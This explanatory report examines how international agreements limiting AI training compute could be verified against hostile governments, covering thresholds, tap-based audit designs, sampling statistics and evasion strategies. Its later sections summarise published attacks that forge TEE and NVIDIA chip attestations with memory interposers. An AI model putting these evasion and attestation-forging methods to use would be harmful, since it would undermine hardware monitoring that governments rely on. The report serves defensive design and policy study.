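# Can the Use of AI Chips Be Verified Against Hostile States, and What Do Algorithmic Progress and Distributed Training Change?

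## What would be verified, and against whom

In arms control, verification means checking that the parties to an agreement keep it. For artificial intelligence (AI), most proposals involve checking how many computer chips a country owns, where they are, and what the country runs on them. No treaty limits AI in this way as of October 2026, but researchers have drafted examples. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes a draft written as treaty articles. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids the largest training runs. Much of the text concerns how two governments that distrust each other could confirm that neither is cheating.

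### Chips, training and inference

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these parameters. In the first stage, pre-training, a developer feeds the model text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts each next token, and a program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Post-training then refines the model. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or do a job.

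Most rules count only the computation that goes into training, but training is not cleanly separate from inference. Reinforcement learning uses much of its computation to produce attempts, which is a kind of inference. A developer can also raise a model's performance by letting it compute for longer when it answers, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out, and a count of training operations misses that gain.

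Nearly all of this work runs on specialised AI chips, which do many multiplications at once. The usual reference point is NVIDIA's H100, which performs up to 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and about twice that in less precise 8-bit arithmetic. Large training runs need thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so companies wire them into clusters inside data centres. FLOP is a total number of arithmetic operations, while FLOP/s is the number hardware performs per second.

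"Compute" covers both operations and the hardware that performs them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who do not speak for the UN, gives five good reasons to check compute rather than anything else: advanced AI needs a lot of it; the clusters are big enough to detect; a government can withhold chips, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm; operations and chips can be counted; and few companies are involved. The Taiwanese firm TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Electricity and algorithms are worse targets for verification because electricity has many other uses and a new algorithm fits on a memory stick, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out.

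### Estimating the computation in a training run

A simple formula gives the approximate computation in a pre-training run:

C = 6ND

Here C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

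For a model with 405 billion parameters trained on about 15 trillion tokens, the calculation gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The Austrian regulator RTR puts the training compute of Meta's Llama 3 405B, a model of this size, at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. The two figures are within 5% of each other.

An H100 does about 10^15 operations per second if it runs at half its peak 8-bit rate, an assumption that Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. At that speed, the example above would take one chip more than 1,100 years, or 10,000 chips about six weeks.

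The formula suits models that use every parameter on every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for those N has to be the number in use. The formula also leaves out failed runs, preliminary experiments and most of the computation in reinforcement learning. A more basic problem for verification is that the developer knows N and D and an outsider does not. A foreign inspector must either confirm those two numbers or multiply the number of chips by their speed and their hours of operation. The second method gives a ceiling on how much computation the developer could have done, and it works only if the inspector knows about all the chips.

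### Declared and undeclared uses

That last condition explains how Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, divide the task. They borrow the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover tries to show compliance, and the verifier checks it. In a treaty, the prover is a government, which answers for the companies on its territory. It first declares its large clusters and what it has used them for. The verifier then has to establish two things.

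Part of verification is confirming that a state's declared uses of its AI chips comply with the agreement. The verifier needs to check both that the chips did the reported work and that this work meets the rules. A government might report a weather simulation when the chips were in fact training a language model, or it might honestly report training a model that never went through a safety test the agreement requires.

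The other is that no undeclared uses exist. A cheat can either run extra work on clusters the verifier already knows about, perhaps at night or by understating how busy the chips are, or build a data centre the verifier doesn't know about. Many chips scattered over small sites count as a hidden cluster for this purpose if one party controls them.

If the verifier succeeds at all of this, compliance follows logically. Dividing the task this way also shows where a scheme is weak, because a rational cheat picks the route with the lowest chance of detection. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of false reports about known data centres but only 20% of hidden ones. The scheme would then catch about 20% of well-informed cheats, and money spent on raising the 95% would be wasted. Baker and colleagues add one exception, that a prover might combine a small violation at a known site with another at a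 hidden site. They propose a safety margin, such as setting each check to detect half the amount that the agreement forbids.

This framework covers only "large-scale" compute, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months, so it largely leaves out small models and small deployments. It also has to protect secrets, because a full declaration would include a model's parameters, training data and code, which are among the most valuable things an AI company owns. The verifier must therefore be able to test them without obtaining a copy. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, from features inside the chips to interviews with staff. Their working paper has not been formally peer reviewed, and they acknowledge that many of the technologies do not yet exist or have not faced serious attack.

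### Compute thresholds in force and proposed

The European Union's AI Act has the best-known compute threshold for regulating AI. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (text as consolidated on 27 July 2026), a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. Such a model counts as a systemic risk, and its provider must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Providers count the compute themselves. They notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold and may argue that their model is an exception, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. The Commission could enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, when its evaluation unit had 36 people, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

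The threshold dates from 2023 and is already becoming outdated. The Commission must amend it when necessary, and by April 2026 experts and EU governments had urged it to do so. That month, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had made no commitment and that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months.

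California's threshold is ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The heaviest disclosure duties fall on developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The governor signed the act on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The state's Attorney General enforces it through civil penalties, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

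The United States briefly had a federal reporting rule. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 covered large training runs and clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit rate. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari points out that both the European and American rules rely on figures that companies report about themselves, and that no regulator has an independent technical means of checking them.

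The draft by Scher and colleagues is far stricter. It bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, so the example run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would be 36 times the limit. It also bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP, which stops people from substantially improving existing powerful models. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data for review before starting, and needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

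The draft also limits hardware. Within 120 days, each country would register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, with locations and serial numbers where available, and keep the chips in declared facilities that are open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Smaller groups of chips could stay where they are as long as nobody networks them together or moves them to escape monitoring.

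The table shows how the two kinds of limit relate. As before, the times are calculated assuming that each H100 runs at half its peak 8-bit rate.

| Training compute | Rule that uses the figure | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Draft agreement: report and obtain approval | 7 days | 17 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | Draft agreement: ban on post-training | 73 days | 3 hours |
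| 10^24 FLOP | Draft agreement: ban on all training | 2 years | 28 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act: presumption of systemic risk | 20 years | 12 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53: transparency duties | 200 years | 117 days |

The largest permitted unregistered cluster would take two years to reach the banned level, which is too slow to be practical, but ten thousand hidden chips would take little more than a day.

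Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses, and they see no political will yet for an agreement like theirs. They would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation went into it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit compute instead. Compute is an imperfect substitute because better methods extract more capability from the same number of operations each year. They therefore set the ban below the level of leading models of 2025, and the draft restricts research as well as training.

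### Commercial, criminal and state adversaries

How well a check must work depends on who is trying to defeat it. Ansari sorts adversaries into three tiers. Companies that want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties would mostly look for weaknesses in software or disguise their work as something else. Well-resourced groups outside government, which would include organised criminals, could also physically attack individual chips with commercially available equipment. Governments can do all this and also have specialised laboratories that can take a chip apart and alter its circuits.

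Laboratory work of that kind is slow, so a country is unlikely to alter thousands of chips one by one. Ansari worries more that a government could pressure a chip designer, factory or packaging plant into building the same hidden flaw into an entire production run. This is a realistic concern for the two countries that matter most, because the United States has NVIDIA and China has Huawei, both of which design AI chips.

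A state also controls the site. Its own guards decide who enters, and it has unsupervised access to the chips between inspections. A company that refused to let the police in would soon face a court order, but no court can send officers into a foreign military base.

Under the draft agreement, national authorities would find and collect the chips on their own territory while foreign inspectors observe. Scher and colleagues concede that this may not give enough assurance if a country deliberately undermines its own search. The government also controls the law, so it can order a company to falsify its records, declare a data centre a military secret, or prosecute an engineer who talks to inspectors. Every threshold now in force depends on a state that wants the rule obeyed, but under a treaty that state may be the one breaking it.

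Verification is still useful, because many states would cheat only if they expected to get away with it. Ansari argues that, against such covert adversaries, tampering with chips only has to leave evidence that inspectors can find later; it doesn't have to be impossible. International nuclear inspections work on the same principle. The argument fails against a government willing to break the agreement openly, and for that case Scher and colleagues rely on sanctions and, ultimately, on disrupting the project.

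Experts disagree about whether hardware can meet even the lower standard between states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that the most optimistic think it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible.

### Why one missed violation can matter

Verification is security-critical when a single undetected violation could decide the outcome, for instance by giving one country a lasting military advantage. Most regulation can tolerate some undetected violations. A tax authority that catches nine in ten large frauds is doing well, because the frauds it misses do not threaten the state's survival.

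The standard then rises for several reasons, including repeated attempts. If each of five independent attempts has a 90% chance of being detected, the chance that at least one goes undetected is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

The incentive to cheat also changes with the stakes. Let p be the probability that inspectors catch a violation in time, G the cheat's gain if it succeeds, and L its loss if caught. A cheat gains on average when (1 − p)G is greater than pL, so deterrence requires p to exceed G/(G + L). That threshold is 50% when the gain equals the loss, and 99% when the gain is 99 times the loss. Governments do not actually calculate like this, and they may misjudge every term, but a moderate risk of exposure still deters less as the prize grows.

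Detection must also come early. Ten thousand hidden H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours, so an inspection that finds the cluster a month later is too late to prevent the run. A low limit helps, since a model just over it is probably not yet dangerous, but the safest course is to find the chips before anyone switches them on.

Scher and colleagues take the most demanding position because they believe that a single artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans, could cause human extinction. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states, even though India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it and North Korea left it. Scher and colleagues regard a similar record as unacceptable for superintelligence. A reader who doubts that one system could cause extinction can accept a lower detection rate. The parties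 to a more modest agreement, such as one that requires safety tests before a model's release, can also accept a lower rate, because a single missed violation might do limited harm.

Very sensitive checks will also sometimes lead to false accusations. For unclear cases, Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification, then moving on to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks and a temporary shutdown of the cluster in question.

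## Designs for checking a known data centre

Inspectors can visit a known data centre, count its chips and attach equipment to it. They still have to find out what the chips compute without learning the operating company's secrets, while the host government may be trying to mislead them. The evidence in this section comes mostly from design studies, which are arguments on paper about what could work under stated assumptions.

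### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 specialists in fields such as computer security, chip hardware and international relations. They define a "layer" as a family of similar methods that together cover the whole verification task, including both declared and undeclared uses. States could in principle verify an agreement with any one complete layer, so building several gives them backups.

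| Layer | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The chip signs a record of what it ran | Gives the most detailed view of the computation | The verifier may not trust the chip's maker |
| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Can suit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned networking hardware |
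| Analogue sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and trusted computers re-run samples of declared work | Can suit existing chips | Measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Needs no new technology | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Simple, with precedents | Accomplices may lie well |
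| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Works without the prover's cooperation | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues outline a plausible answer to every problem they found with the first three layers, which are technical, but conclude that a cheat could probably get around all three until engineers make substantial progress on a list of research problems. For network taps, engineers need a way to prove from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work. For sensors, the verifier needs to know how quickly an efficient operator would finish a given job, because otherwise a cheat can overstate how long the job takes and use the spare time for something else. Both methods also need small computer clusters that the two sides can guard together.

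A defence that seems plausible on paper is weak evidence of security. The same researchers devised both the attacks and the defences, but a government could have a large team search for attacks for years and keep its discoveries secret.

The value of several layers also depends on how independent they are. Suppose three layers each miss 30% of violations. If their failures are unrelated, only 2.7% of violations will escape all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But some failures will have a common cause. The tap and sensor layers both rely on trusted computers to analyse the data, so one flaw in those computers could defeat both. A government that frightens its engineers weakens both whistleblowing and interviews. If a common cause defeats every layer in 10% of cases, adding more layers vulnerable to the same cause cannot bring the miss rate below 10%.

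Adding devices to existing chips is cheaper than replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing four million H100s at $120 billion, assuming $30,000 each. Precise monitoring might still need a tap or sensor for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices. One sensor per server rack would be easier but less precise. Taps are also useless on encrypted traffic unless the prover shares the key. Some undeclared work could go undetected within the margin of error. The researchers think external devices best suit the early years of an agreement, because the same small fraction of a country's chips could do more later.

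### Recording traffic without revealing it

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes one tap-based design in much more detail. The system is meant for rival states, and engineers could fit it to existing data centres. Its targets, which no one has yet met, are to take weeks or months to deploy, use parts that are already available, and cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. Cankaya published the draft partly to attract corrections, and it includes many questions for specialists.

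Cankaya wants the design to produce a record that can identify every forward pass, a single run of a model's calculation from input to output. Two governments might agree that every model needs approval before use, and that nobody may use an approved model for fraud, covert propaganda or help with weapons. Inspectors could tell almost nothing about whether a data centre follows these rules from the number of operations it performs. The hardest violation to catch would be an approved model doing forbidden work. Cankaya argues in the draft that a system that can catch this can also catch unapproved models and secret training.

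Engineers first divide the chips into groups, or pods, and make sure each pod can communicate with the outside only through monitored cables. In a data centre that answers users' questions, a pod might hold a few hundred chips. Questions enter through the cables, and the model's answers leave the same way. Network taps on the cables copy both, along with all other traffic, such as file transfers and maintenance commands.

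The tap then turns each batch of data into a hash, a short string that anyone with the original data can recompute. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the data, or find different data with the same hash. The hash is therefore a cryptographic commitment, meaning that once the verifier holds it, the prover cannot alter the record unnoticed. Only hashes leave the site. The prover keeps the full data, or a way to regenerate it exactly, and writes a log of what each stretch of hashes represents.

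The tap is deliberately simple. It runs no software, cannot be reprogrammed, and cannot distinguish a conversation from a file transfer, so it gives an attacker little to exploit. Similar equipment is already common in business. The stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, for example, uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp traffic on its network in Frankfurt. This shows that copying fast traffic is practical, but not that the equipment would withstand tampering by a hostile owner, since a stock exchange has no reason to sabotage its own monitors.

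### Examining a random sample

At any later time, the verifier can choose hashes at random and demand the underlying data. The prover loads the data into a set of isolated computers inside its own site. Cankaya recommends at least three: one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They should have different hardware and software, so that a single flaw cannot affect them all.

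Each computer goes through the same steps:

1. It recomputes the hashes to confirm that the data is what the tap recorded.
2. It reassembles the files and compares them with the prover's log.
3. It re-runs the declared calculation and checks that the output matches.
4. It judges whether the work was allowed, for instance whether the model was on the approved list.
5. It compares its verdict with those of the other computers.

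The system releases a result only if the computers agree. When nothing is wrong, the verifier receives little more than a confirmation of the hashes it asked about.

If the prover cannot produce data that matches a hash, it has failed the audit outright. A re-run that gives a different output is harder to interpret, because the prover may have lied or the equipment may have malfunctioned. Exact matches are also difficult to achieve, because AI chips round numbers as they calculate and the result can depend on the order of operations. The prover would have to record details such as the software version and how many requests the chips processed together.

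Keeping the records also lets the verifier recheck old data with better software, so anyone who cheats has to evade tests that nobody has written yet. That may deter a government that fears exposure years later, but it will not stop a violation that achieves its aim within weeks.

### Avoiding chips that both sides must trust

A simpler system would use one tamper-proof chip that both governments trust. Cankaya advises against spending much effort on this because nobody knows how to prove that a complex chip contains no hidden flaw. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon without changing its layout. Even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal the change. Nuclear arms control specialists have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

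In this design, each side needs to trust only its own computers, and both sides inspect the simple optical parts that connect them. The most important part is a fibre splitter, made of glass fibres fused together so that the same light travels down two paths. It has no circuits that could hide a program. Either side can examine a splitter under a microscope, or remove it at short notice and take it to a laboratory.

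The splitters let each side watch the other's devices. The verifier's tap could leak the prover's secrets along with the hashes, so a splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends, and the prover recomputes the hashes to check that nothing else is there. The tap might still hide information in the timing or wavelength of the light. To prevent this, a device belonging to the prover converts the light into an electrical signal and back, and sends it on at altered times. This device could change the message, so another splitter sends a copy back to the tap for comparison.

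Re-running a model quickly takes AI chips, which are too complex for either side to vouch for. Cankaya proposes that a small trusted computer give an untrusted AI chip the inputs but not the result the prover claimed. A compromised chip then can't just return the claimed result and has to do the calculation. This protection is incomplete because the prover supplies the inputs and might hide the claimed result in them for a compromised chip to find. Comparing results from chips by different makers would make that harder.

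The verifier can also leak information by making its own computer fail on purpose. If the computers disagree, no result comes out, and the missing result conveys one bit. Even a few bits could matter when the computers handle a company's most valuable data, so the two sides would have to agree on a maximum rate of faults.

### What the design leaves out

The largest gap in these designs is that they don't cover hidden data centres. Taps record activity only at the sites that have them, so catching a forbidden training run anywhere else would depend on tracking chips and searching for hidden sites.

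Cankaya also does not explain how to install the equipment securely. The system works only if engineers wire every tap correctly and the prover never adds another cable. Guards, cameras or sensors would have to watch the equipment continuously, and inspectors would have to examine random samples of it. The draft assumes that seals alone will not stop a capable state in the near future.

Training is harder to monitor than inference, even at a known site. The chips in a large training run constantly exchange enormous amounts of data, so a boundary around a few hundred of them would cut across the busiest links. A boundary around the whole cluster would avoid this, but inspectors would see less of what happens inside. Chips could do extra work and send nothing past a tap until they had a result to deliver. Inspectors could instead tap the internal links, but engineers are still investigating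 whether simple splitters work at the speeds those links run at.

Two further checks would help. In the first, the operator would have to explain almost all outgoing traffic as the product of declared work, though it is not yet known how much of a real data centre's traffic an operator could explain. In the second, the verifier would compare the declared work with the chips' total capacity. This comparison is essential for ruling out undeclared work, but the draft only outlines it briefly.

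A cheat might also send data past the taps by radio, sound or signals in the power lines. Cankaya thinks that shielding and jamming could hold such leaks below a kilobit per second, and that this is much more achievable than stopping them entirely. At one kilobit per second, a 405-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take about 100 years to send out. The limit would therefore keep a secretly trained model inside the building, but its owner could still ask it questions and read the answers, because the channel could carry about 20 words of text per second.

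### Deterring a covert adversary

Cankaya argues, using an idea from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, that not every part of this system has to be perfect, even if the adversary is a government. A covert adversary, unlike an open attacker, can't keep failing and trying again, because a single failure is enough to expose the violation. By the earlier formula, cheating isn't worthwhile when the expected loss from being caught, pL, exceeds the expected gain, (1 − p)G.

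This means that the verifier can check a small sample. If a fraction f of all workloads is illicit and the verifier audits n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose a data centre runs 1,000,000 workloads a day, 100 of them illicit, and the verifier audits 1,000 a day. The illicit fraction, f, is then 0.0001. The chance of catching at least one illicit workload is only about 10% on the first day, but the cumulative chance rises quickly over the following days.

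| Time | Audits | Chance of at least one catch | Illicit workloads run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| 7 days | 7,000 | 50% | 700 |
| 30 days | 30,000 | 95% | 3,000 |
| 60 days | 60,000 | 99.8% | 6,000 |

The chance of detecting illicit use depends on the illicit share and the number of audits, and hardly at all on the size of the data centre, so even a very large site can be checked with relatively few audits. Cankaya illustrates this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically, without revealing the data, that a computer did a calculation correctly. If they become practical enough, they could replace the isolated computers on the site. In the example, a company with 200,000 chips handles 17 billion requests a day and sets aside 100 chips, which produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof succeeds, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.028%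 of the requests were illicit.

0.028% of 17 billion is nearly five million requests a day. That many short answers might be harmless under an agreement that limits training, but very harmful under one that bans propaganda. The estimate also uses the proof time for a model with only 13 billion parameters. Cankaya expects each proof to take about ten times as long for a model 100 times larger, if proof time keeps growing at the rate measured on smaller models.

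All these figures hold only if auditors recognise every violation they examine. If they recognise only one in ten, the 30-day chance of detection in the first example falls from 95% to 26%. Checking a model against an approved list is straightforward, but deciding whether a conversation about chemistry is part of a weapons project takes judgement, and a cheat can disguise the conversation.

### False alarms

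Audits will also raise false alarms. Suppose one in every 1,000 audits does so. Over 30 days, the verifier would get about 30 false alarms and, if the prover is cheating as in the example, about three real ones. Each alarm would then have only a one in eleven chance of being real.

A verifier couldn't reliably tell from the number of alarms whether a country was cheating. An honest country would average 30 a month, but chance alone would often take the number above 33 or below 27. A government that wanted to cheat could therefore blame its three real violations on faulty equipment. But a verifier that treated every alarm as a treaty violation would soon destroy the agreement.

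The verifier therefore needs a second, more careful test for each alarm. If that test clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps all the real ones, three real alarms and an average of 0.3 false ones remain that month. Repeating the calculation should clear an alarm caused by a random memory error, but software that misjudges an unusual workload will make the same mistake every time, so someone would have to look at the data. Cankaya calls for testing in advance to learn what typically causes false alarms, and for an agreed procedure that gradually reveals more information until the two sides can tell an error from cheating. The draft doesn't specify that procedure. Without one, the 95% figure describes the chance of raising a real alarm, which is easier than proving a violation.

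### Decisive gains and rehearsed attacks

By the same formula, a 95% chance of detection deters a government that weighs up the odds, unless it values success at more than 19 times what it would lose by being caught. But the 95% figure assumes the verifier has 30 days to detect the cheating. If one day of cheating is enough, the chance of detection is about 10%, and the government is deterred only if the loss from being caught is more than nine times the gain from success.

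The penalty for cheating may also matter less once the cheating has succeeded. Sanctions are a serious threat to an ordinary country, but much less so to one that has just gained a decisive military advantage.

Sampling works well against large violations. If a secret training run made up 5% of the recorded workloads, 60 random audits would have a 95% chance of finding it. The greater danger is small workloads with large consequences. A government might use an approved model to solve one critical step in a weapons programme, or make a small but important change to a model it already has.

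Rehearsal is a deeper problem. The formula assumes that each audit is an independent chance to catch the cheat. If the cheat has found a trick that fools every audit, 30,000 audits are no better than one. A government could build a copy of the whole system and practise on it in secret, where failure would have no consequences. By the same formula, 300 successful rehearsals in a row would give the government 95% confidence that its attack fails no more than about 1% of the time.

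Even that may not be good enough for repeated use. If failures are independent, an attack that fails 1% of the time has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 uses. Cankaya adds that the attacker would have to defeat every layer at once, every time. The attacker would also have to make the monitors produce convincing false records, because the verifier would notice missing hashes if the monitors were switched off.

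The prover would also have to rehearse its attack on an imperfect copy of the verifier's equipment. It could buy the same cables and splitters, but it would have to guess at details of a computer that the verifier built at home, and it couldn't practise against future software. These defences make a purely digital attack difficult, but they protect less against a corrupt guard or a component sabotaged before installation, since either could help an attacker past several layers at once.

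The covert-adversary argument is therefore strongest when a violation is large or lasts for months and the government committing it has much to lose from exposure. A government that no longer cares about exposure can expel the inspectors. The flow of hashes would stop, which would immediately warn the other side, but the government would keep the chips.

### Feasibility ratings and lead times

The timeline for making any of this work is uncertain. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) rated dozens of methods and estimated how long each would take to design and put in place. A "high" rating means they know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means the method needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably manage in a year. "Low" means the method is a very difficult technical project or politically unrealistic.

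| Method at a known site | Feasibility | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and identifying chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Detailed records of training runs | High | Under 1 year |
| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Comparing power use and similar signals with a known pattern | High | Under 2 years |
| Joint monitoring of entrances and perimeter | High | Under 2 years |
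| Adding up all declared computation | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Re-running parts of declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Secure processors attached to AI chips to monitor or restrict them | Medium | 2–5 years |

Limiting data flow is the most promising method if governments need something soon. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group but only slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could easily carry text, but they would make ordinary training across several groups difficult, because the groups have to keep exchanging updates to the whole model.

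Serving a model to users takes far less bandwidth than distributed training. A group serving 1,000 users at 50 tokens per second each, with four bytes per token, needs to send 200 kilobytes per second. At that speed, sending one full set of updates for a model with 405 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would take about 47 days, and a training run normally needs thousands of such exchanges. Inspectors could enforce the bandwidth limit with network equipment and cameras, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart warn that the limit could also block legitimate work with images and video, and that better distributed training methods could defeat it.

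Adding up declared computation has a different weakness. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A company might therefore declare a run of 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. If the company has exaggerated the repetition, up to 5 × 10^24 FLOP could have gone into something else. That is five times as much as the training run that the draft agreement in the previous section would ban.

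Scher and Thiergart describe the ratings as quick, preliminary estimates in which they mostly have low confidence. They assume worldwide political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they call their assumptions very optimistic. A lead time of two years starts when somebody funds the work at the level they assume, not when the report was published in November 2024.

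The ratings also describe how easily people could build a method, not how well it would resist a state. Keeping records of training runs rates "high", for example, but someone must check the records before they prove anything. If a method relies on signals such as power use, a cheat might disguise training as inference by running it about 20% more slowly, a delay that a government could easily tolerate. Scher and Thiergart want checks to make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long.

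They remain hopeful because giving inspectors more access can replace technology. If no secure device can examine a company's code, inspectors can read it themselves, which needs no research but requires a government to show foreigners some of its most valuable secrets. Verification could therefore begin soon if governments were frightened enough to accept intrusive inspections. Otherwise, they will have to wait for technology that in most cases needs years of work.

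### Parts that engineers have built

Engineers have started work on several of the components. According to Baker and colleagues, the British AI Security Institute has run a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The pilot used the security features of existing chips to test a model for safety while keeping sensitive information confidential. It shows that confidential testing can work between willing partners, but it did not test whether the chips would withstand a hostile government trying to break them.

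For the tap-based system, the engineering firm Amodo Design has compared types of network tap and run early experiments on wiping a computer's memory in a way that others can verify. Researchers at Rice University programmed a network switch to remove hidden signals from passing traffic. A treaty would probably need a switch with these functions fixed in its circuits, which nobody had made when Cankaya wrote the draft. Cankaya has also reproduced the exact calculations of a model with four billion parameters, though the software is not yet efficient. The complete system was still a design, and Cankaya wanted experts to look for weaknesses in it on paper before anyone tested it in a laboratory.

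## Laboratory attacks on secure hardware

Cankaya's design avoids relying on any single complex chip. A more common proposal relies on each AI chip to report what it has run, in a form that its owner cannot fake. Companies already sell chips that do something similar, so researchers have been able to attack real products.

### How a chip reports what it runs

The report depends on a digital signature, which a chip produces using a secret number called a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce one. NVIDIA fuses such a key into each H100 at the factory, as Ansari describes. Whenever the chip starts, a check called secure boot confirms that NVIDIA signed its firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware.

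The chip can then sign a statement of the software and settings it has loaded, a process called attestation. A remote verifier can compare the statement with what the chip should be running. This check is of little use if the owner can change the program afterward, which a trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent. The TEE keeps the program and its data in a protected area and encrypts the memory with keys that the machine's operator never holds.

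NVIDIA sells a version of this as Confidential Computing, which lets a company rent data-centre machines without the provider reading its data. The AI chip and the server's main processor (CPU) each produce an attestation, and the AI chip releases the session keys only after both pass, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The system's security therefore depends partly on a CPU from Intel or AMD.

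NVIDIA's Blackwell generation can protect groups of up to eight linked chips. But *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that the attestation does not yet cover the software that manages the links or the tables that route data across them. A training run on 10,000 chips would need 1,250 groups of eight, and a verifier would still have to establish how the groups worked together.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that attestation gives no information about where a machine is and requires trust in the vendor's keys. NVIDIA, or a government with power over it, could in principle certify a chip that doesn't behave as described.

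### Attacks published in 2025 and 2026

A server's main memory sits outside the CPU, on modules that plug into the circuit board. The TEE encrypts the data it stores there. In four recent attacks, researchers placed a small board called an interposer between the CPU and a memory module, where it could observe or disturb the encrypted traffic.

WireTap only observes encrypted data. Intel's encryption always turns the same data at the same memory address into the same scrambled text, so researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University could build a dictionary matching scrambled text to the original data. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, redirects data from one memory address to another. Intel has acknowledged that both methods can expose the attestation keys of SGX, its TEE for individual programs. According to Keysight (2025), Battering RAM can also falsify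 attestations from AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects whole virtual machines (simulated computers that share one server). Both attacks target servers with DDR4 memory, an older standard.

The Georgia Tech and Purdue team then extended its work to DDR5, the current memory standard. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* taking an attestation key from an Intel machine that had every official security update. With that key they could sign a statement that any computer was running protected software, whether or not it was. The forgeries also worked for TDX, Intel's TEE for whole virtual machines, which NVIDIA's Confidential Computing can rely on.

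That let them bypass NVIDIA's attestation without extracting a key from an NVIDIA chip. They presented a genuine attestation from an NVIDIA chip in a different computer as their own, then ran AI software without any protection while still passing the check. The demonstration used applications built with dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network. This is the most worrying result for treaty verification, because a government could use genuine attestations from some chips to certify work done on others.

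Better software might tie each attestation more tightly to one machine, but this has proved difficult. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of binding an attestation to the network connection it should secure. None stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. The weakness affected a system that Meta uses for WhatsApp.

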